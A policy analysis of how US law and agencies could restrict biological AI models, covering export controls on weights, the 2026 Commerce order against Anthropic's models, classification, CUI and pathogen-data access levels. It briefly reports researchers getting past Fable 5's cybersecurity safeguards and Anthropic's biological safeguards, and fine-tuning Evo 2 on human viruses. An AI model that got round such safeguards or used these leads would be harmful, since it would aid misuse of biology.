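The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is an exception that lets the government impose secrecy on an entirely private invention. The patent office screens new applications and shows defense agencies any whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that it would, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. Anyone who knowingly breaks the order risks up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force at any time.

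The act would rarely apply to a biological model, because it only covers people who ask for a patent. The start-up might apply for one on its training method, or on an antibody that the model designed. The application would have to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but would not have to include the weights. A secrecy order could then stop the start-up from publishing the method. The government would have no application to examine if the start-up kept the method as a trade secret, and there would be little left to protect if the start-up had posted a paper and the code before applying.

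### The January 2025 rule on weights

Export controls are the most direct power the government has over private technology. The Commerce Department can require a licence to share technology with a foreign national even inside the United States, a transfer known as a "deemed export". This matters in biology, where many university teams include foreign students.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

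Few biological models come anywhere near that threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of letters in the training data.

A DNA model with 40 billion weights, trained once on 9 trillion letters, would need about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 2% of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a lower threshold for biology, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations. This DNA model would have used about 20 times that many. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

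The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The administration promised a replacement, but its form and timing were unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Commerce still had a policy of not enforcing the original rule a year later.

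### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the government brought back export controls in a very different form. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Both models were three days old. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to selected organisations and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to its ordinary customers (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone, including Americans,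 because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners using Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Atlantic Council reports that, in exchange, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

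Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed Commerce had never used this power before. Commerce's regulations also let it tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

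Mayer Brown finds several weaknesses in this legal basis. The most serious is that Anthropic's customers never receive the models. They send questions over the internet to a model that stays on the company's servers, and Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person.

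In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for new controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce and Anthropic reached their deal while that case was pending, so no court ruled on whether the department had the power it used.

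### Whether biology figured in it, and whether it could

The publicly known reasons for the restrictions did not involve biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse, and officials feared that foreign spies could use it for hacking. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick cited the laws on military intelligence but gave no other basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. Before classifying a government model, a careful official would determine whether public models can already do the same work, and the four members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had done this for Fable 5.

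Commerce might have a firmer basis for acting on a biological model. Just Security notes that the 2018 act also allows is-informed letters about activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. If a foreign military institute offered to buy the weights of the start-up's virus model, Commerce could require a licence for the sale. The dispute about remote access would not arise, because the weights would leave the country. A worldwide ban on foreign users because one of them might be a terrorist, however, would have many of the same weaknesses as the June letter.

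*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) mentions that the rules on arms exports and the president's emergency economic powers might also apply to AI. The arms rules would be most relevant to a model built for a military purpose, which would usually already be under a government contract.

Even a lawful export control would restrict a model much less than classification would, because Americans could still use it in the United States. Anthropic cut off Americans because it had hundreds of millions of users and couldn't tell which were American, but a biology start-up with 40 customers could quickly check their passports. A university might find compliance harder, since it could have to exclude some of the foreign researchers who built the model.

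Export controls are weakest against open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The rules also generally exempt technology that its owner has already published for anyone to use. A university might therefore need a licence to send a model's weights to one colleague in Beijing, but not if it had already posted them publicly, even though public release is the greater risk when a model is dangerous.

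The Atlantic Council's article proposes replacing private letters with a public process. The Commerce Department would publish the abilities that can trigger a restriction, and would act only on a written finding from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that already tests models under agreements with developers. To shut down a widely used model in an emergency, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. These are good ideas for biology as well, but a very detailed public list of dangerous biological abilities could guide someone who wanted them. Officials might therefore publish the general ability and the threshold but keep the test questions secret.

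### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order meant to make such confrontations unnecessary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a secret process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials and the developer would choose those partners together.

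Section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers still control when they release a model.

The order does not mention biology. A model that works only with proteins has no hacking ability, so under the order's test it could not become a covered frontier model, however good it was at designing viruses. A general model like Fable 5 could qualify because it is good at hacking. Officials given access to it for 30 days might then also test its knowledge of biology, if the terms allowed it.

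The framework could be broader than the order, but outsiders can't check. The administration finished it in August and still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare that October, reported that nobody outside knew which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt for the time being but that the administration was considering including them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The exemption matters a great deal for biology because many biological models come from academic groups that publish their weights.

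Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress article that is openly hostile to the administration but careful about dates. Two weeks after the Commerce letter, OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it released the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

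Just Security published the opposite reading of the order, that courts would quickly block any real permit system because Congress has not authorised one. Both readings could be right, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its flagship product for 19 days may not want to wait for a court. Conner's evidence is convincing for the largest AI companies, which have expensive launches to protect and are in daily contact with officials. It is much less clear that a ten-person protein company would feel any pressure, or that anyone in government would notice its launch. WilmerHale expects the order's provisions to spread into procurement standards and contracts, and a small company that sells to the Pentagon would probably encounter them there first.

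### Conditions on federal money

The government funds a large share of American biology research and can attach conditions to the money. It did so twice in 2026, but both times it imposed few requirements on AI developers.

The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research replaced one from 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies when researchers plan to create or modify a biological agent in a way that counts as "dangerous gain of function", which roughly means that the agent would become more harmful or spread more easily. The policy applies even if a computer produced the design.

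The policy largely exempts purely computational work, so a university team could train a model on virus sequences, use it to rank thousands of mutations by how much they would help the virus spread, and post the weights online before the policy applied. It would apply when the team planned to make the top-ranked virus. This is sensible if the danger lies mainly in the laboratory work, but it does nothing about someone who downloads the weights and has no federal grant to lose.

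The policy of 5 November 2026 on DNA synthesis is meant to catch that stranger when they order the DNA. Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers, which have to verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy also covers purchases of benchtop machines that make DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and tests for suppliers.

The funding condition leaves two gaps. The start-up with the virus model relies on private investment, so the condition doesn't stop it from using a supplier that doesn't screen. NIST has also warned that current screening might fail to detect new sequences designed by AI. Earlier in 2026, a group of researchers, biotechnology firms and AI companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone, which would close the first gap but not the second. Currently, the only federal biosafety law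 with enforceable penalties is the one behind the Select Agent Program, which covers a fixed list of pathogens and toxins.

Agencies could do more through funding conditions. An agency that pays for a model's training could require the university, as a term of the grant, to test the model for dangerous abilities before posting it. This would need no new law and would cover the academic groups that export controls and the voluntary framework mostly miss. Neither 2026 policy includes such a requirement.

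### What developers choose to do

Little of this is compulsory for a purely biological model, so much depends on what the developer chooses to do. The clearest example is OpenAI's managed access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. The company announced the arrangement in May 2026, a little over a week after President Trump postponed signing an order on pre-release review (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI sponsors outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

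Livermore, one of the users, combines GPT-Rosalind with its supercomputers and simulations to design and evaluate medical countermeasures. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, told Buntz that the collaboration is examining whether such tools can help scientists interpret complex data and identify stronger candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to build the model into a system that screens mutant enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using it to develop vaccines faster, including against an Ebola strain that has no licensed vaccine. The users OpenAI approves are doing the defensive work that critics of secrecy worry about losing, though a graduate student with a good idea and no institution to vouch for them would have trouble getting access.

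Other developers restrict the model itself by leaving some viruses out of the training data, as with Evo 2 and ESM3. OpenAI also pays outsiders up to $50,000 for finding a universal way around ChatGPT's biology safeguards.

These safeguards do fail. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including those that block users in certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm. If scientists doing their jobs can get past the safeguards, a determined attacker probably can too. The case also suggests that the safeguards are blocking some legitimate work.

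Voluntary limits bind only the company that adopts them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, publish the findings, and answer to a government agency. Congress has not passed such a law.

### When a laboratory adapts a company's model

Buntz describes Livermore's scientists using GPT-Rosalind alongside their simulations and does not mention retraining. If they do not retrain it, the weights do not change and OpenAI's model keeps its private status, even if some of its answers are classified or CUI.

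The government has more options once it retrains a company's model. If Livermore licenses a copy of a company's protein model and fine-tunes it on government measurements, an official can consider classifying the new weights, whatever the licence says about ownership. The company can keep selling its original model. It might own the new version under the contract but have no employee with the clearance to open the file.

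Someone might object that most of the new file is still the company's work and that only a little of it reflects secret data. But the two parts are easy to separate. If W is the original set of weights and W′ is the fine-tuned set, the change is

ΔW = W′ − W.

If the company has published W, anyone who gets W′ can subtract W from it in minutes and study what the government's data added. Officials should therefore treat all of W′ as carefully as ΔW. If the company has kept W secret, W′ also contains its trade secrets, so neither the company nor the government can safely release W′ without the other's agreement.

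Information that flows back to the company is a harder case. If the company used the fine-tuned weights to improve its commercial model, secret information could end up in a product sold worldwide, and the government would then have grounds to restrict a model it previously couldn't. A contract can forbid this, but it can't easily stop the company's engineers from remembering that a particular training technique worked well on antibody data. They are free to use the technique unless a classification guide or the contract covers it.

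The cleanest arrangement is to store ΔW as a separate set of weights on the laboratory's computers and leave the company's file untouched. The laboratory can then restrict access to the small ΔW file and treat the company's large one as an ordinary commercial product. The drawback is that ΔW fits only the version of the model that Livermore trained it on, so each time the company releases a better version, the laboratory has to repeat the fine-tuning on the secret data and decide again how to mark the result.

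## How the forms of control differ in practice

Suppose a team of scientists has built an AI model that designs antibodies against a dangerous virus. They started from a public protein model with 7 billion weights and fine-tuned it on a million laboratory measurements of how tightly antibodies bind to different versions of the virus. The US military stocks one antibody drug against this virus. The model can suggest improvements to the drug and predict which mutations would help the virus escape it.

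What happens to the model next depends on who built it and what officials decide:

- Livermore builds it and posts the weights online.
- Livermore builds it for the Pentagon, which holds the weights as CUI because they have a military use.
- Livermore builds it, and an official classifies the weights as Secret.
- A start-up builds it with private money, and the Commerce Department then requires a licence before any foreign national receives the weights.

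The table compares the four cases. The rules for the Secret model come mainly from the 2009 White House order on classification, and those for the CUI model from the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| | Posted openly | CUI | Secret | Company model under export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone | People with a lawful government purpose | Cleared people who need it for government work | The company's customers |
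| Vetting | None | No clearance, but usually a sharing agreement | Clearance, nondisclosure agreement and training | The company's own checks, plus nationality |
| Computers | Any | Federal systems, or outside ones that meet NIST SP 800-171 | Approved classified systems | The company's choice |
| Foreign colleagues | Yes | Sometimes, by agreement | Mainly through a release to their government | With a licence |
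| Publishing the weights | Already done | Only after the agency approves release | No | Legally uncertain |
| Licensing the model | Yes, but few will pay | To partners on government work | To cleared contractors on government work | Freely to Americans in the US |
| Testing for danger | Anyone | Testers the agency accepts | Cleared testers | Testers the company accepts |
| Appeals | Not needed | Agency, then ISOO, then the president | Agency, then an interagency panel | Commerce Department or the courts |
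| Maximum penalty for disclosure | None | Depends on the law behind the marking | Usually 10 years in prison; life or death for spying | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

### Access and outside partners

The largest practical gap is between CUI and Secret. To use the Secret model, a scientist needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a reason connected with government work. Agencies must establish that reason before they start the clearance process, so a university immunologist can't get cleared just in case there is an outbreak. Officials could also put the model in a special access programme, which adds restrictions for exceptionally vulnerable information. Most people with a Secret clearance then couldn't use it either.

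The order lets agencies waive the "need to know" requirement for historians and some former officials, but not for biologists who want to check whether a model works.

A model controlled as controlled unclassified information (CUI) is much easier to share than a classified one. The agency should sign an agreement with an outside partner where feasible. If it can't, but its mission requires sharing, it can still hand over the weights and strongly encourage the partner to protect them. Marking is also simple, because the regulations accept a notice that appears at login for files that have no pages to stamp.

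A Danish colleague could download the open model immediately. The agency could arrange to share the CUI model with her institute, unless an export rule or another limit on sharing prevented it. The order on classification allows releases to foreign governments, for example with the consent of the agency that produced the information, so she would probably have to wait for the US and Danish governments to agree before she could get access to the classified model. The start-up would need a licence to give her the weights even if she worked in its California office.

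The difference would also affect drug companies. The start-up can license its model to any American firm for any product. Livermore could share the Secret model with a cleared contractor, but only for work that helps the government, so the contractor couldn't use it to design a commercial cancer drug.

### Testing for danger

If Livermore posts a model's weights, anyone can test the model. This matters because developers don't foresee everything their models can do. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop, gives AlphaFold as an example. Its developers built it to predict the shapes of proteins, and other scientists later used it to design proteins that stick to a chosen target. A dozen cleared testers working through an agency's checklist might well miss a use like that.

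The choice of reviewers also affects the verdict. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA, told the workshop about a paper his company wrote with Microsoft on AI-altered proteins that slip past DNA screening. The outside reviewers disagreed widely about how risky the paper was, depending on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, said his company asked its reviewers to stick to concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily. For a Secret model, the agency picks the reviewers and frames the question, and nobody outside can tell whether different reviewers would have reached a different answer.

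However, a government laboratory can do tests that outsiders can't. Diggans pointed out that nobody can responsibly make the proteins a model designs just to find out whether they would be good weapons, which leaves many claims of danger as opinions. Héctor García Martín of the Berkeley laboratory suggested doing some risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities. Classifying a model as Secret might therefore reduce the number of people who can test it but improve the evidence about its dangers.

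Openness doesn't guarantee testing either, because anyone may test a downloadable model but no one is responsible for doing so. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports researchers' warning that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

The CUI model falls in between. The agency can bring in university testers who lack clearances, and can give the model to Congress or its auditors at the Government Accountability Office without a written agreement. An independent group that the agency dislikes would still struggle to get a copy.

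### Who hears an appeal

A Livermore scientist who thinks the Secret marking is wrong can challenge it and eventually reach the interagency appeals panel. The panel's permanent members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser. Neither the Department of Energy nor any health agency has a seat. The panel is well equipped to judge whether a document would embarrass an ally, but it might have to decide about an antibody model without a biologist among its members. If the scientist wins, the head of the agency can appeal to the president.

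Agencies have no fixed deadline for answering a CUI challenge, but they must tell the challenger when to expect an answer. A challenger who disagrees with the answer can appeal to ISOO and then, through the White House budget office, to the president.

The start-up has the least predictable route for challenging controls. It can argue with the Commerce Department or sue, but the dispute over Anthropic's models ended before a court could rule on the department's powers. If Commerce believes the start-up is about to break the rules, it can suspend the company's export privileges for up to 180 days without hearing its side first.

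### Penalties for disclosure

Mulligan and Elsea (2023) explain in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* that no single law punishes every leak of classified information. Prosecutors rely most on the Espionage Act of 1917. A scientist who deliberately gave the Secret weights to a journalist could face up to ten years in prison. Passing them to a foreign government could bring a life sentence or, in limited circumstances, death. Taking the file home to keep could bring up to five years under a separate law. Losing it through gross negligence is also a crime but is rarely prosecuted.

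If the scientist leaked the model during an epidemic so that hospitals could use it, those good intentions would be a weak legal defense. A jury might sympathise, but Mulligan and Elsea found no case in which a leaker was acquitted because the public interest justified the disclosure.

The Espionage Act protects information about the national defense, whether or not it is marked classified. The government must show that disclosure could damage the United States or help a foreign country. The CUI model could meet that standard because it predicts how a virus might resist a drug stocked for soldiers, but a model of seasonal flu probably would not. Prosecutors can also use other laws for unclassified material. They once charged a drug enforcement official with stealing government property for leaking restricted but unclassified documents.

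Apart from those laws, the penalty for disclosing CUI depends on why the information is CUI. The CUI regulations contain no general criminal penalty, but if a particular law protects the information, that law's penalties apply. An agency can also discipline its own staff where it already has the power to do so.

A wilful export violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, longer than the maximum for an ordinary leak of Secret information. The start-up could also face a civil penalty, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page puts at $374,474 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Selling the weights abroad for $3 million without a licence could therefore bring a penalty of up to $6 million. The bureau, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, can also ban a company from exporting,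 which might do more harm to a small firm with customers overseas.

Enforcement of export controls has become much tougher. Penalties totaled about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. An official quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* still considers the fines too low to deter violations.

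These export penalties apply only if the weights go abroad or to a foreign national. An employee who gave a copy to an American rival within the United States would not break the export rules, though the start-up would have good reason to sue.

### Whether someone else could build the same model

Secrecy achieves little if another team can build an equally good model. That team would need computing and data, and the computing for this antibody model costs almost nothing.

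Each measurement pairs an antibody with a piece of the virus, about 450 amino acids altogether, so a million measurements contain 450 million letters. The usual estimate for one pass through the data is

6 × 7 billion weights × 450 million letters ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations.

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, one pass takes about 13 hours and ten passes cost about $400. At the same rates, training the previous section's 40-billion-weight DNA model from scratch would cost about $4.6 million. Salaries and failed attempts would add to both figures, but a university could afford the ten passes, and many companies could afford to train the DNA model from scratch.

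The measurements are much more expensive. A-Alpha Bio received a $2.4 million subcontract, which insideHPC reported in 2023, and later won another $14.5 million from the Pentagon to generate more data and train models on it, according to GeekWire's *A-Alpha Bio lands $14.5M from Department of Defense*. Neither figure is the price of a particular dataset, but they show that most of the money goes to measurements.

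Such data is scarce partly because there are so many possible changes to test. If the part of a virus that an antibody binds has 200 amino acids, there are 3,800 possible single changes and about 7.2 million possible pairs of changes. Even a complete set of results for one antibody may be of little use for predicting results for another. Dante Ricci's team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes new antibody datasets as difficult to generate. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies study, good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.

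The value of classifying a model's weights depends heavily on whether its training data is public. If Livermore had trained the model on published measurements, classifying the weights would delay a competent team only until it had the same idea and rented computing power. If the measurements are unpublished, the other team has to repeat millions of dollars of laboratory work or settle for a worse model. The measurements then need at least as much protection as the weights, because anyone who stole the data could recreate the model for the price of a cheap laptop.

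The cost of the data wouldn't stop a foreign government, which could easily find $17 million, roughly the sum of the two awards. One participant at the National Academies workshop suggested that access controls might be more likely to deter people without state backing, who generally have less money. Secrecy therefore protects better against a small group that would download a finished model than against a rival country's weapons programme. The small group would still have to do the laboratory work, which may be the harder part.

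Officials should also compare the model with simpler tools before assuming it is worth classifying. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that some older methods, which look at which parts of a sequence have stayed the same through evolution, can match AI on certain tasks, including predicting some traits of viruses. If one of those methods finds the same escape mutations as the model, classifying the model as Secret protects very little.

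### Speed in an outbreak

Suppose the virus starts spreading. GUIDE, the Pentagon's real antibody programme, allows 100 days to get a drug candidate to the first human trials. If Livermore retrains the model on samples from the outbreak, deciding whether to classify the new version could take up to 30 of those days. A challenge to the decision could take longer than 100 days, because the challenger may have to wait 120 days before going to the appeals panel. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a challenger who is turned down and appeals within the agency may have to wait another 90 days.

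Officials can share information faster in an emergency. When there is an imminent threat to life, the head of an agency can disclose classified information to people without clearances. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. CUI has a simpler exception, which lets an agency waive the normal requirements in urgent circumstances, including when it shares the information with outside organisations.

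These exceptions work better for sharing a warning than for sharing a model. An official can tell a hospital director over the phone that a drug has stopped working, but the hospital may have neither a suitable computer for a 14-gigabyte file of Secret weights nor anyone who knows how to use it.

Livermore could avoid much of the problem by keeping the model's weights and sending partners the antibody designs. Under the order, staff are already supposed to prepare material at the lowest classification level they can. A drug company needs an antibody's sequence to manufacture it, and the sequence doesn't necessarily reveal what the model has learned about escape mutations. If officials agreed in advance that the designs were unclassified, partners could start making the antibodies within hours.

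But then every outside request has to go through Livermore. If 50 research groups each want ten runs and the cleared staff can process 20 runs a day, the last group would wait 25 days for its results. With an open model, all 50 groups could start on the first day and try things Livermore's staff hadn't thought of, such as adapting the model to a related virus in another country.

There is some evidence that restrictions meant to stop attackers also hinder people developing treatments. Sofroniew acknowledged at the workshop that leaving viral sequences out of ESM3's training data had made the model less useful to people working on vaccines and other treatments. Classification wouldn't make a model less capable, but most of those people couldn't use it.

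For the antibody model, the delay is a stronger objection to secrecy than the loss of outside testers. An agency can clear a few more testers in a year without an epidemic, but it can't clear every laboratory that might be useful during one, because it doesn't know which ones they will be.

### Theft and leaks

The best argument for classification is that it protects the weights from theft. Agencies must keep classified information on systems that block unauthorised users, and anyone who breaks into a government computer to take it risks up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Export controls mainly restrict whom the start-up can send its weights to, so protection against hackers depends largely on how much a small company spends on security.

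The national laboratories themselves still have work to do on securing model weights. Slides in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* list this task as part of one of the mission's 21 challenge areas.

Classified material can still be stolen, especially by insiders. Mulligan and Elsea describe the case of Joshua Schulte, who gave the CIA's hacking tools to WikiLeaks. The case is a worrying precedent for model weights because, as with those tools, a stolen copy works as well as the original.

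Classified information stays classified after a leak. If someone posted the Secret weights online, outsiders could run the model on their own computers, but Livermore's scientists would still have to use it in a secure room. The same rule applies to CUI. It makes some sense, because otherwise a thief could declassify anything by publishing it, but it prolongs the burden of secrecy after most of the benefit is gone.

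### When an equally good model is free to download

The start-up is free to post its model's weights before the Commerce Department looks into it. The public would then have a model as good as the one in Livermore's secure room. A would-be attacker would download the start-up's model, so Livermore's Secret marking would no longer keep the capability from anyone. Livermore's partners might also switch to the start-up's model because it was easier to get.

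This situation is plausible. Gitter told the workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about publishing papers and post their models on their own websites. No journal editor or government official sees those models before release. The government's model could easily be the more thoroughly tested of the two, yet nobody would be able to use it.

In principle, the classification should then end, because the order requires officials to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the legal tests. But officials first have to notice the start-up's model and compare it with their own. Unless they had already decided that a matching public model would trigger declassification, they might not make the comparison until the next review of the classification guide, which could be five years away.

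There may still be a reason to keep Livermore's model secret. A foreign intelligence service that downloads the start-up's model learns one company's guess about which mutations make the soldiers' drug ineffective, whereas with Livermore's it would learn what the Pentagon believes about its own stockpile, and perhaps which mutations the Pentagon has overlooked.

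## Which government models should be restricted

Officials may classify a biological model that meets the legal tests, but they don't have to, so someone must decide which models are worth restricting. Biosecurity researchers have published several proposals since 2024. Nearly all would leave most biological data and models open. The proposals differ on whether to control the data or the finished model, and on who should decide.

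### The advice from Johns Hopkins

In September 2024, the Department of Energy asked for public comments on FASST, its plan to build large scientific AI models from classified and unclassified data. Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) replied that November for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*. They focused on models with "pandemic-level risks", meaning those that could make it much easier to bring back a dangerous extinct virus or create a new pathogen that could start a pandemic in people, animals or plants.

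They recommend a formal review, weighing benefits against risks, before the department lets anyone use its resources to build such a model. Even if a model is approved, the department should never release it openly. Scientists would work on it inside government systems secured against both hackers and insiders, and any university or company that received a copy would have to meet similar standards.

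The department should also withhold the weights of a model that is not yet dangerous if someone could make it so by fine-tuning. This is the broadest part of the advice and the hardest to apply. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Bloomfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the model on those viruses. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. If an improvement like that were enough to justify withholding a model's weights, the department could release few capable DNA models. Hanke and colleagues presumably mean something much more dangerous, but the department would need good tests to tell which models could be made that dangerous.

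Most data would stay public. Hanke and colleagues call data "highly sensitive" only if it meets two conditions. It must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could modify to cause one, and it must reveal something useful for misuse, such as how the pathogen spreads or evades drugs. Photographs of flu viruses would usually not meet the second condition. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for the sensitive data.

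The department would set its risk thresholds before testing a model, which would make it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. Testers would never make the most dangerous designs, but they might check whether a model can make a harmless microbe spread better. Hanke and colleagues would also have the department keep the detailed test results secret, because these could help an attacker.

The department does not seem to have replied, as a web search found no published response. FASST ended after the Biden administration left office, and the Genesis Mission replaced it. By July 2026, Genesis involved more than 15 federal agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The order that created Genesis requires vetting and security but not a review of whether to build a dangerous model.

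Pannu (2025) has since taken part of the advice to Congress, testifying in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should have the authority to define which abilities of biological models are dangerous. The center would revise the list at least every six months and develop tests to use before a model is built and before it is released. This would improve on the 2024 version, in which the Department of Energy would have judged its own projects.

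### Five levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues would control the data that goes into a model. Their Biosecurity Data Levels sort new pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea in *Science* that February. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should be able to download it anonymously.

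| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Examples of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and fungi | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden markers in the data |
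| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Trusted research environment, decoy data |
| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand | As level 3, plus facial recognition |

GUIDE, the Pentagon's antibody programme, shows how much defensive work the upper levels would cover. New measurements of how coronavirus variants escape antibodies would probably fall into level 3 or 4. The scan of escape mutations that the GUIDE team has already published would stay public, because the rules would apply only to new data. Jaime Yassif defends this limit in an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. She argues that removing public data from the internet probably wouldn't work and could harm public health, and that most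 of the data future models will need does not exist yet.

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would use a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they can work on sensitive data but not take it out. An approved researcher sends in code, the code runs on an isolated machine, and a reviewer checks the results before they leave the system. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already let researchers study patient records this way.

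Bloomfield and colleagues would bar anyone who trains a model on the most hazardous data inside such a system from exporting its weights. For a national laboratory, this would in practice settle a question the classification order leaves open, because the weights would take on the data's restriction without anyone having to prove what the model had memorised. University partners could still use the model without a security clearance.

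Existing environments have not had to handle large AI training runs, which would need special computing clusters. Monitoring would also be difficult, because nobody has good records of how scientists normally use this kind of data. If a platform had 10,000 users and its software wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, staff would have to investigate 100 innocent people a month.

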